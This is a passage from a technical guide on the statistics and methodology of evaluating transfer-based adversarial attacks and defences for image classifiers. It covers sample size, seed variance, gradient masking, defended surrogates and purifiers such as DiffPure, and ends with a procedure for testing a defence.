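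Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the lead an attack needs for statistical significance. If two attacks disagree on 10% of 1,000 images, a single planned comparison requires a lead of about 2.0 percentage points. With Bonferroni correction, comparing one new attack with the 26 others requires 3.1 points, and comparing all 351 pairs requires 3.8. Evaluators therefore need many fewer images if they name the few comparisons that matter before running the test. The correction has to count every comparison they would have reported if the result had been favorable.

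### What more images cannot repair

A larger sample reduces only random error. The two halves of Ozbulak and colleagues' image set each contained more than 9,400 images, so chance alone should change the success rate on either half by only about one percentage point. But the success rates differed greatly between the halves because one contained the fragile images. If a filter favours easy or difficult images, attacking more of the images that pass it makes the measured success rate more precise but does not remove the bias.

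The choice of models can cause the same problem. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, RAP and another gradient-based attack, SMI-FGRM, have almost equal average success rates, 53.6% and 53.9%. But RAP leads by 12.7 points on VGG-16, while SMI-FGRM leads by 21.0 points on HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image. Without HGD, RAP would have the higher average by 1.4 points. Testing 50,000 images would measure the 0.3-point gap very precisely, but the order would still depend on whether the benchmark included HGD.

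### When 5,000 images are worth the cost

Using 5,000 images is most justified when comparing against published results that lack per-image outcomes. The results can't be paired in that case, and even 5,000 images on each side give only a 50% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. A large sample is also useful when the success rate itself matters, for instance to someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier, or when a new attack improves on an old one by only a point or two. Another reason to use the same 5,000 images as TA-Bench or RobustBench is that other results on those images already exist.

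For many other purposes, 5,000 images are customary but not necessary. If both attacks run on the same images and disagree on 10% of them, 1,000 images are enough when a difference of less than 3 points would not change the conclusion. If the smallest difference that matters is 5 points, 500 images are enough unless the attacks disagree on more than about 16% of them. If it is 1 point, 5,000 images are too few at 10% disagreement.

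An evaluator can use the computation saved on images to test more surrogates. Attacking 1,000 images on each of five surrogates takes about as much computation as attacking 5,000 on one, if the surrogates are similar in size. In TA-Bench, changing the surrogate moved average target accuracy by up to 26 points, while going from 1,000 images to 5,000 narrows the confidence interval at 50% accuracy by only 1.7 points on each side. An evaluator with limited computation should therefore usually add surrogates before adding images beyond the number the formula gives.

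The evaluator should fix the number of test images before the test. Adding images until a difference becomes significant produces far more false positives than the stated 5%, because each new look at the results is another chance for a random difference to pass the significance threshold. If the planned sample leaves the order of two attacks unclear, the evaluator can report the difference with its interval and not rank one above the other.

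## Repeating the evaluation with different random seeds

Many papers report a success rate as an average over several runs and a spread, such as 22.80 ± 0.55. The meaning of the spread depends on what changed between runs. A new seed may change only the attack's starting point, or the run may also use new test images or a newly trained surrogate.

### What a seed can change

| What the seed changes | Evaluations it affects |
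|---|---|
| Starting point of the perturbation | PGD and other attacks with a random start |
| Augmentations during the attack | DI, Admix, added noise, dropped patches |
| Choice of test images | Any evaluation that draws a new random sample |
| Training of the surrogate | Evaluations that train or fine-tune their own surrogates |
| Training of the generator | Attacks that use a generator network |

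FGSM, plain I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are deterministic, so running them again on the same images and surrogate gives the same adversarial examples, apart from tiny numerical differences. The standard deviation of their success rates over five seeds on fixed images would therefore be about zero, however imprecise those rates were.

In Torchattacks, a public attack library, PGD uses a random start by default, so its results depend on the seed unless the evaluator turns that option off. The random start seems to have little effect on average success. Li and colleagues found that PGD and I-FGSM, which has no random start, performed similarly in TA-Bench, with PGD slightly weaker in most cases.

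Changing the attack's random seed also has little effect in white-box tests. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard set of attacks, with four seeds on each of four models, and accuracy changed very little. Transfer results could vary more, since runs that do equally well on the surrogate may do differently on the target.

*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) identifies two sources of randomness in training a surrogate: the initial weights and the random batches of training images. An evaluator who downloads one set of public weights does not see this variation.

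### Five runs from eight surrogates

In the paper that introduced the skip-connection attack, SGM, Wu and colleagues attacked Inception v3 from eight surrogates, using 5,000 images that all eight classified correctly. They ran ten-step PGD with and without SGM, at a limit of 16/255 and a decay factor of 0.5, and repeated each attack five times. The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation (%).

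| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23 ± 0.69 | 28.92 ± 0.45 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.38 ± 0.41 | 43.43 ± 0.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.80 ± 0.55 | 36.71 ± 0.55 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.98 ± 0.83 | 38.38 ± 0.53 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.56 ± 0.75 | 44.84 ± 0.14 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.71 ± 0.60 | 57.38 ± 0.14 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.90 ± 0.31 | 60.45 ± 0.42 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01 ± 0.59 | 65.48 ± 0.23 |

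SGM's advantage is far too large to come from the choice of seeds. It is 13.9 points with ResNet-50, and even the smallest gap, 5.7 points with ResNet-18, is more than six standard errors if we treat the two attacks as if they used separate samples of 5,000 images. The main conclusion therefore didn't need five runs. Repeated runs matter more for small differences, such as the 0.2 points between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 under PGD, which is well within the variation between runs.

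### Separating image variation from seed variation

Let pᵢ be the chance, over attack seeds, that the attack succeeds on image i, and let p be the average of pᵢ over all eligible images. The evaluator runs R seeds on each image and records sᵢ, the share of those runs that succeed. For a given image, sᵢ varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R. A different image would also have a different pᵢ. The law of total variance adds these two contributions:

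Var(sᵢ) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/R

The success rate is the average of sᵢ over n independently drawn images, so its variance is n times smaller:

variance of the success rate = Var(pᵢ)/n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nR)

The choice of images and the attack's randomness both add uncertainty to the measured robustness. Using more seeds reduces only the uncertainty from the attack's randomness, while using more images reduces both.

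With a single seed, the two terms add up to the usual p(1 − p)/n, because Var(pᵢ) = E[pᵢ²] − p² and E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = p − E[pᵢ²]. The ordinary standard error from one run therefore already includes the attack's randomness, and calculating it does not require several seeds.

If the images stay fixed, the variance between runs is only E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/n. This leaves out the first term, so it doesn't measure how much the success rate would change on other images.

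For example, suppose an attack never succeeds on 66% of images, succeeds half the time on 22% and always succeeds on 12%. The average success rate is 0.22 × 0.5 + 0.12, or 23%. The two parts of the variance are

E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.055

Var(pᵢ) = 0.22 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 − 0.23² = 0.122

With 5,000 images, the standard error is 0.60 points for one seed and 0.52 for five, and it would still be 0.49 with unlimited seeds. The standard deviation between runs on the same images would be 0.33 points. Dividing that by √5 gives 0.15, which is a fair standard error for the five-seed average on these particular images but less than a third of the standard error for new images.

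Miller uses the same decomposition for language-model tests and warns against pooling the repeated answers. Here, treating the results from five seeds on 5,000 images as results from 25,000 separate images would give a standard error of 0.27 points instead of 0.52.

Running more seeds reduces variance more when many images have intermediate chances of success. In an example of Miller's, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per item then reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

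The decomposition assumes that each image gets its own random draws. If the software applies one random resize to a whole batch, outcomes within the batch are no longer independent, and the variation between runs can be larger than the formula predicts.

### Did the five runs use the same images?

The spreads in the skip-connection study are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether each run used new images. Wu and colleagues write that they selected 5,000 images at random and ran the attack five times with different random seeds.

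The PGD runs seem to use new images for each seed. Redrawing 5,000 images each time would give a standard deviation of about 0.6 points at these success rates, and the published standard deviations range from 0.31 to 0.83. Averaging the variances over the eight surrogates gives a standard deviation of 0.61 points, compared with an expected 0.63. Attack seeds alone could produce this much variation only if every image were about equally easy to attack, or if images shared random draws.

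The range from 0.31 to 0.83 is not surprising, because five runs measure a standard deviation poorly. For roughly normal results, its relative uncertainty is about

1/√(2(R − 1)) = 1/√8 ≈ 35%

A true value of 0.6 would therefore often appear as anything from 0.4 to 0.8, and sometimes fall outside that range.

Other results in the paper also suggest that something besides the attack seed changed. FGSM attacks from ResNet-152 to VGG-19 succeeded on 41.96 ± 0.52% of images, and MI-FGSM attacks on 65.42 ± 0.60%. Neither attack is normally random, so both standard deviations should be close to zero on fixed images.

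But the SGM results point the other way. Their average spread in the table above is 0.38 points, while new images would give about 0.69. The released code also suggests fixed images, since Wu and colleagues provide a single set of 5,000 and describe it as the dataset used in the paper. The evidence is too mixed to settle the question. (Anyone rerunning the code should check the decay factors, because the two example commands pair 0.2 with DenseNet-201 and 0.5 with ResNet-152, the reverse of the paper's settings.)

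Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) reported smaller spreads in a later extension of the study, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, which again used 5,000 images and five runs. For PGD from ResNet-50 to ten targets, the standard deviations ranged from 0.06 to 0.58 points, with a root mean square of 0.25. Drawing new images for each run would give a standard deviation of about 0.56, so the results fit much better with fixed images and new attack seeds. If that is what the researchers did, attack randomness accounts for only about a fifth of the total variance, and using five seeds instead of one would reduce the standard error by only 8%.

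### How much does retraining the surrogate matter?

Retraining the model can affect results more than changing the attack seed. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) tested the fine-tuning method of the same name by running each attack three times, each time with a different set of 2,000 images, a separately trained ResNet-50 and a new random seed. The perturbation limit was 4/255, and the base attack was I-FGSM with 50 steps. The next table compares the reported standard deviations with those that new images alone would produce, according to the usual formula. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

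| Target | I-FGSM | Expected from images alone | I-FGSM with LGV | Expected from images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3 ± 2.4 | 1.1 | 95.4 ± 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 ± 0.9 | 1.0 | 85.5 ± 2.3 | 0.8 |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5 ± 1.6 | 1.0 | 82.1 ± 2.4 | 0.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5 ± 0.6 | 0.8 | 69.3 ± 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VGG-19 | 16.6 ± 0.9 | 0.8 | 67.8 ± 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Inception v3 | 5.3 ± 1.0 | 0.5 | 25.3 ± 1.9 | 1.0 |

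I-FGSM has no randomness of its own, so its variation across seeds must come from the images and the surrogates. Against ResNet-50, this variation is about twice what new images alone would explain. By itself, this is weak evidence that the surrogates contribute, because a standard deviation from three runs is uncertain by about 50%.

The LGV results on ResNet-152 and WideResNet-50 are more convincing. Their standard deviations are nearly three times the values expected from images alone, which suggests that training contributed about two points. Some of that may come from LGV's fine-tuning, which is also random. The two rows share the same three surrogates and sets of images, so they are not independent evidence. The original surrogates' clean accuracy varied by only 0.14 points, so it would not have revealed a difference in how well attacks transferred from them.

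The results in the 2020 paper by Gubri and colleagues show no clear training effect. They come from three runs of I-FGSM on 5,000 images, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and five targets. Under the l-infinity norm, the standard deviations ranged from 0.32 to 1.09 points and averaged 0.63, about what new images alone would give. The paper calls these "attack runs", so it is unclear whether the surrogate changed between them.

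A cleaner experiment would change only the surrogate's training seed, as *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) does. The researchers trained two surrogates with the same algorithm, architecture and data but different random weights, and attacked both with identical settings. They then counted how often the two sets of adversarial examples had the same outcome on 100 target models.

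The results of generator attacks also depend on the seed used to train the generator. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) gives separate results for several seeds of an attack that trains a generator against VGG-16. Target accuracy ranged from 56.75% to 57.38% on CIFAR-10, from 57.37% to 62.02% on a dataset of aircraft photographs, and from 41.02% to 44.04% on ImageNet. A lead of one or two points over such an attack could therefore disappear with a different training seed, even with a test set of many thousands of images.

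This also limits what we can conclude about architecture from the skip-connection study. Wu and colleagues argue that, within a family of networks, more skip connections make adversarial examples more transferable. With SGM, ResNet-101 beats ResNet-50 by 1.7 points, but the study uses only one trained network per architecture. Retraining both could plausibly change the gap by 1.7 points. Training randomness is much less likely to explain the 29-point difference between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201.

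### Five seeds or five times the images?

Attacking 5,000 images for 100 steps, with one copy per step and one surrogate, takes 500,000 gradient computations. Repeating the attack with five seeds takes 2.5 million in total, the same as running one seed on 25,000 images. The next table compares these options for the invented attack above. The last column is for a paired comparison with a similar attack.

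| Images | Seeds | Gradients per attack | Standard error of one success rate (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 2,500,000 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 2,500,000 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

For a single success rate, extra images are the better use of computation. With any fixed budget of nR attacked images, the second term of the formula stays the same however the evaluator divides the budget, while the first term falls as n rises.

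Seeds are much more useful for comparing two similar attacks. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two attacks' chances of success on image i. The variance of the measured difference is

Var(dᵢ)/n + (E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] for attack A + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] for attack B)/(nR)

If the same images are easy for both attacks, Var(dᵢ) is small and most of the uncertainty comes from the seeds. The last column of the table assumes a Var(dᵢ) of 0.01 and the earlier seed variance of 0.055 for both attacks. Running five seeds then reduces the uncertainty almost as much as using five times as many images. This helps when no more images are available, as with the 1,000 competition images.

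The evaluator can measure the seed variance in a small pilot by running one attack twice on the same images with different seeds and counting how many outcomes change. The chance of a change on image i is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the share of changed outcomes estimates E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]. In the invented example, about 550 of the 5,000 outcomes would change. If only 50 changed, running more attack seeds would waste computation.

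Using more images or more attack seeds doesn't reduce the variation from training the surrogate. Suppose retraining changes the success rate with a standard deviation of 1 point. Testing one surrogate on 25,000 images would give a standard error of about 1.0 point for the average over possible surrogates. Testing five surrogates on 1,000 different images each would give about 0.7 points with a fifth of the gradient computations. Training five networks takes a lot of computation, but evaluators can sometimes use existing ones. For the LGV tests, Gubri and colleagues used ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained with the same settings and different initial weights.

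### Allocating runs and labelling error bars

A deterministic attack needs only one run for each surrogate and set of images. For a random attack, two runs with different seeds on pilot images will show whether more seeds are worthwhile. If the evaluation concerns one public set of weights, the remaining computation should usually go to more images, up to the number needed for the required precision. Three to five seeds on the same images may be worthwhile when comparing random attacks whose results are close.

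Testing a claim about an architecture or a way of training surrogates requires several independently trained networks. Three are enough to reveal a large problem but give only a rough estimate of the variation. The same applies to generators.

The evaluator should choose the seeds before the test and report the average over all of them, not the best run. To calculate a standard error that applies to new images, the evaluator averages each image's outcomes over its seeds, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by the square root of the number of images. This standard error includes variation from images and seeds, but not from training the surrogate. Measuring training variation requires separate results for each trained surrogate.

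The error bar then needs a label stating its source. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) reproduces a reporting checklist under which authors should state which factors varied, how they calculated the bar, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend into impossible values. One result in the skip-connection study, 99.84 ± 0.20%, extends above 100%.

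A clear report of the invented attack's result would be "23.0%, standard error 0.5 points for new images, from 5,000 images with five attack seeds each and one fixed surrogate". It could also include "standard deviation between seeds on these images, 0.3 points". If the report gave only "23.0 ± 0.3 over five runs", readers couldn't tell which kind of variation the 0.3 measured.

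## Testing defended models and interpreting a low success rate

A high transfer success rate on a defended model shows that the model is vulnerable within the perturbation limit. A low rate is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a better attack, or the same attack from a different surrogate, might have succeeded.

### Accuracy under attack is an upper bound

A model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly whatever the allowed perturbation:

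robust accuracy = share of images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which rules it out for large models. An evaluator instead runs a few attacks, A₁ to Aₖ, and measures

accuracy under the attacks = share of images with f(Aⱼ(x)) = y for every j from 1 to k

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within epsilon. Running k attacks tests only k of those perturbations per image, so the share of images classified correctly under all k attacks is at least as high as robust accuracy. Adding another attack can lower this measured share but never raise it. Certification methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, though the bound is often far below the true value.

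Transfer tests alone would have overstated the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by at least 18 percentage points.

The second formula counts an image as surviving only if every attack fails on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this image-by-image count over separate totals for each attack. Suppose three attacks fool a model on 80, 70 and 60 of 1,000 images, and on 150 distinct images in total. Accuracy is 92% under the strongest single attack, but robust accuracy is at most 85% when all three are counted.

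### When transfer beats a white-box attack

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including computing the perturbation on a surrogate, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best transfer attack. If transfer examples fool a defended model more often than PGD run on the model itself does, the PGD attack has failed, and its low success rate is not evidence that the model is robust.

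The usual cause is gradient masking, where nearby images fool the model but its gradients do not lead the attack to them. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to one of eight evenly spaced levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. A transfer attacker doesn't need that gradient. The eight levels are about 36 apart on the 0 to 255 scale, so a change of 16 pushes roughly 44% of values across a rounding threshold, and the defence then enlarges each of these changes to 36.

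*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits set in the defences' own papers. The table lists the causes of gradient masking and the repair for each.

| Cause | Example | Repair to the white-box attack |
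|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong gradients | Rounding the pixel values | Run the step normally, but use the gradient of a smooth approximation to it |
| Random gradients | Resizing the input at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Passing the image through a network many times | Search over a different set of variables that avoids the long chain |

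Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs. Random search may find adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed, a larger epsilon may not increase success, or an attack with unlimited perturbation may succeed less than 100% of the time. A single-step attack may also beat an iterative one, but this is a warning sign only for white-box attacks. In transfer, FGSM can beat I-FGSM even on an undefended network, as it did earlier on Inception v3.

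Overall success rates can hide a partial failure of the white-box attack. Suppose a white-box attack fools a model on 300 of 1,000 images and a transfer attack fools it on 120, including 50 on which the white-box attack failed. The white-box attack succeeds more often, as expected, but it missed at least 50 vulnerable images, so robust accuracy is at most 65%, not 70%. Carlini and colleagues advise looking at such images individually to find out why the white-box attack failed on them.

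A transfer attack that does worse than the white-box attack does not rule out masking, since both attacks may be weak.

### What AutoAttack covers

RobustBench tests its models with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous attacks failed to fool the model with. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model instead of using its gradients. Square Attack therefore gives some protection against overestimating the robustness of a model with masked gradients. None of the four uses a surrogate model, so a transfer test adds a different kind of evidence.

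Croce and colleagues exclude from the RobustBench leaderboard defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably: those that have zero gradients, make random choices when classifying, or run an optimisation loop on each input. AutoAttack also raises a flag when its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved against each model. RobustBench is still a common source of defended models, including for the two studies of defended surrogates discussed next.

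Running AutoAttack on a defence of an excluded type can give a very misleading result. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a randomised ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for the ensemble.

### The surrogate needs a defence too

Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers testing a defence with transfer attacks use a surrogate as similar to the defended model as possible, and also try a strong adversarially trained model as the surrogate. Many benchmarks still attack defended models only from undefended surrogates. For example, Wang and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 to attack all five defences in their main comparison of gradient-based attacks.

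*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much this matters, using nine attacks and 181 models. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the targets' average error (%) over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with median accuracy under white-box AutoAttack.

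| Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98 | 77.41 | 26.83 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28 | 14.82 | 21.28 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22 | 57.43 | 32.38 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34 | 30.04 | 32.56 |

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks were more successful when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. The average attack from an undefended surrogate raised the error of defended models by only 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. An evaluator who used only undefended surrogates would have concluded that the defences stopped almost all transfer.

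Fenaux and colleagues estimate that using only undefended surrogates understates the error of defended target models by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from the defended surrogate produced 29.47% error, compared with 16.89% for the best attack from undefended surrogates. The ImageNet figure comes from a game in which the defender sometimes deploys an undefended model. When the target is always defended, the corresponding errors in the results table are 36.41% and 32.01%, a difference of 4.40 points.

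Both estimates compare the best attacks. Across all nine, the average understatement is 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on ImageNet. Two attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when the surrogate was undefended, but they were also among the weakest.

The robustness of the defended surrogate seemed to have little effect on transfer. Fenaux and colleagues used ten defended CIFAR-10 models as surrogates, ranging from least to most robust, and found correlations between robustness and transfer of −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

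### Why a robust surrogate can look strong or weak

The result for undefended targets seems to contradict earlier evidence. Jiang and Chen found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a much better surrogate than a standard one, even against standard targets. PGD from the robust Swin-B in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also did well against standard networks, averaging 78.5%, or 72.8% without the one target that has the same architecture as the surrogate.

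Those experiments used an epsilon of 16/255, which probably explains much of the disagreement. At 4/255, the same study found weak transfer between a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Across PGD and six more advanced attacks, the success rate was at most 2.2% from the standard network to the robust one and 6.4% in the other direction.

Zhao and colleagues tested PGD and RFA at two perturbation limits. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate. The table gives each attack's success rates (%) on undefended targets.

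| Target | PGD, 8/255 | RFA, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | RFA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 53.9 | 22.7 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 50.7 | 19.4 | 72.7 | 68.7 |
| Inception v3 | 28.0 | 32.5 | 43.6 | 81.1 |
| ViT-B | 12.7 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 73.3 |

Doubling epsilon from 8/255 to 16/255 raised RFA's success by about 50 points on every target, far more than it raised PGD's. Zhao and colleagues explain that RFA is weak at 8/255 because its surrogate was trained to resist perturbations of that size. The attack barely fools the surrogate at 8/255, so it has little effect on other models. At 16/255 it does fool the surrogate, and the perturbation then affects patterns that many other networks use.

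A robust surrogate is therefore not always stronger than a standard one. Against undefended targets, it may be far better at 16/255 and far worse at 4/255. Tests of defended targets should include a robust surrogate at every epsilon.

### Transfer among robust models, and how to normalise it

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also attacked four robust classifiers from one another at 4/255. PGD succeeded on 5.8% of images on average, and OPS, the strongest transfer attack on standard models, on 5.9%. These rates are low partly because the targets are hard to fool by any method. To allow for this, the study divides transfer success by white-box success on the same target:

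normalised transfer success = transfer success rate on the target / white-box success rate on the target

The next table applies this to the published rates, averaging transfer over the three other robust surrogates. All figures are percentages.

| Target | PGD, transfer | PGD, white-box | PGD, normalised | OPS, transfer | OPS, white-box | OPS, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 32.2 | 22 | 7.9 | 13.4 | 59 |
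| ConvNeXt-B | 1.7 | 14.2 | 12 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 24 |
| ViT-B | 9.8 | 42.0 | 23 | 10.8 | 17.4 | 62 |
| Swin-B | 4.7 | 32.4 | 14 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 45 |

Normalising helps when comparing targets under one attack. PGD transferred four times as well to ResNet-50 as to ConvNeXt-B, but ConvNeXt-B also resisted white-box PGD better. After normalising for this difference, the ratio is less than two to one, so much of ConvNeXt-B's advantage comes from general robustness rather than specific resistance to transfer.

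Normalising by each attack's own white-box success rate is misleading when comparing attacks, because an attack can raise its score by doing worse in the white-box setting. PGD and OPS transfer about equally well, but OPS's normalised score is more than twice as high because it is a weaker white-box attack on these models. Dividing both attacks' transfer rates by PGD's white-box rate removes this distortion, and the averages over the four targets become 18% for PGD and 17% for OPS.

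The choice of measure also affects the study's main argument, that robust models share weaknesses. PGD from the robust ResNet-50 fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images and the three other robust models on 4.5% on average, so the raw rates show no extra transfer within the robust group. The normalised scores are about 6% for the standard model and 14% for the other robust models, which is reasonable evidence that robust models share some of their few remaining weaknesses. It does not mean that an attacker would succeed more often against them, so the raw rate is the better guide when deciding whether to deploy a model.

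Dividing transfer success by white-box success inflates the ratio when the white-box attack is weak or hindered by gradient masking, and the result can even exceed 100%. A better denominator is the number of images on which any tested attack fooled the target. The ratio is then the share of images known to be vulnerable on which the transfer attack succeeded, and it can't exceed 100%. It is still imprecise for very robust targets because so few images are counted. OPS fooled ConvNeXt-B on only 22 of 500 images in the white-box test, and its transferred examples fooled it on 4 to 8.

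### DiffPure and PubDef under transfer attacks

Some defences clean the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into natural images. According to Zhao and colleagues, its developers reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training. PubDef instead trains the classifier on adversarial examples transferred from 24 public models, so it specifically targets transfer attacks.

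Zhao and colleagues tested both at 16/255. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified, with an adversarially trained network and an undefended ViT-B for comparison. CDA and GAPF are generator networks trained against a ResNet-152, and PGD and DI used a standard ResNet-50.

| Attack | Adversarial training | DiffPure | PubDef | Undefended ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
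| PGD | 22.1 | 13.1 | 48.7 | 21.2 |
| DI | 22.9 | 16.1 | 85.5 | 36.9 |
| GAPF | 23.4 | 28.9 | 99.3 | 72.5 |
| CDA | 26.0 | 62.0 | 98.1 | 82.1 |
| RFA | 62.0 | 69.4 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

DiffPure is less robust to CDA and RFA than tests with PGD and DI alone would suggest. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the texture of the perturbations. DiffPure removes fine, noise-like changes, but the smoother patterns of CDA and RFA remain. NRP, a purifier trained on smooth perturbations, has the opposite weakness. CDA fools it on 3.9% of images and the momentum attack PI-FGSM on 93.3%. Results from Wang and colleagues fit the same explanation. Their patch-wise attack, which spreads changes over neighbouring pixels, fooled DiffPure on 38.3% of images, compared with 8.7% for I-FGSM.

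The adversarially trained network resisted every attack in the table except RFA, the only one that used a robust surrogate. Under the other attacks, its error stayed within four points of its clean error.

PubDef did worse than the undefended ViT-B against every attack except RFA. But Zhao and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the 4/255 at which PubDef's developers tested it. Carlini and colleagues stress that an attack refutes a defence's claim only if it stays within the limits of that claim. The results show that PubDef's protection doesn't extend to 16/255, but they don't show how well it performs at 4/255. The same caution applies to RFA's success against the adversarially trained network, which had trained against perturbations of only up to 8/255.

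DiffPure has also been tested at 4/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attacked eight purifiers, including DiffPure, using a simpler diffusion purifier, DDIM, as the surrogate and averaging the gradient over five random runs at each step. This attack, PGDTransfer, succeeded on 63.6% of images against DiffPure, compared with 6.0% for PGD on the classifier alone. Success again depended heavily on the surrogate's defence, and was below 8% on DiffPure when a simple blurring filter replaced DDIM.

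However, every purifier in that test protected the same ResNet-50, and the attacker had full access to it, so only the purifier was unknown. The study chose this setup to isolate transfer between purifiers, but the 63.6% may be too high for an attacker who must also guess the classifier. The test is closer to an approximate white-box attack, so the result is strong evidence against DiffPure's white-box robustness at 4/255.

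The classifier behind a purifier may also explain some disagreements between benchmarks. HGD, a denoiser, let through 84.5% of PGD examples in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 5.9% of I-FGSM examples in Wang and colleagues' tests. Both sets of examples were generated on ResNet-50 at 16/255. PGD ran for 50 steps and I-FGSM for 10, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 79 points. A report on any purifier should name the classifier it protects and state whether the attacker had access to that classifier.

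### Is transfer a realistic threat or only a check?

Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic of the three kinds of attack. A company can prevent white-box attacks by keeping its model's parameters secret, and it can limit the number of queries per user. Neither measure stops a transfer attacker, who needs only a suitable surrogate and one chance to submit the image. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also challenges the realism of the standard white-box test, reporting that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at 8/255.

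Carlini and colleagues, however, hold that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to transfer attacks within the same perturbation limit, but the reverse is not true. They accept that a defender may keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. A classifier's parameters are not easy to replace, because the model has to be retrained. If they leaked, the old model could also be an excellent surrogate for attacking its replacement. The detection result is weak evidence too, since AutoAttack is not designed to evade a detector and a real attacker might try to.

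Hiding whether a model is defended seems to help the defender little. Fenaux and colleagues calculated the gain when the attacker can choose the best of the nine attacks, and found it was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points of accuracy on ImageNet.

The right tests depend on the claim. Showing that a model is robust within 4/255 requires white-box tests, with transfer attacks as a check on them. Transfer and query-based tests can be the main evidence that a service resists outsiders who can't see its parameters, but this claim holds only while the parameters stay secret. Even then, the measured accuracy is an upper bound, because an outsider may have a better surrogate than the evaluator did.

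The two claims also need different summaries. Counting an image as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds on it gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. The success rate of the best single attack is a fairer estimate of the risk from an outsider who has one attempt per image and can't know which attack will work on it.

### A procedure for testing a defence

1. Write down the claim before testing: the norm, epsilon, what the attacker knows and how many queries the attacker may send. Report any result outside those limits separately.
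2. Measure the accuracy of the complete system, including any purifier or detector, on clean images and on images with random noise of the same size.
3. Run white-box attacks first. AutoAttack is a good start for a deterministic classifier with usable gradients. Other defences need an attack designed for the whole system, and random ones need gradients averaged over many draws.
4. Choose at least four surrogates: the same network without the defence, an independently trained copy with it, a model with a different defence, and an undefended model from another family. Leave out any model that helped to train the defence.
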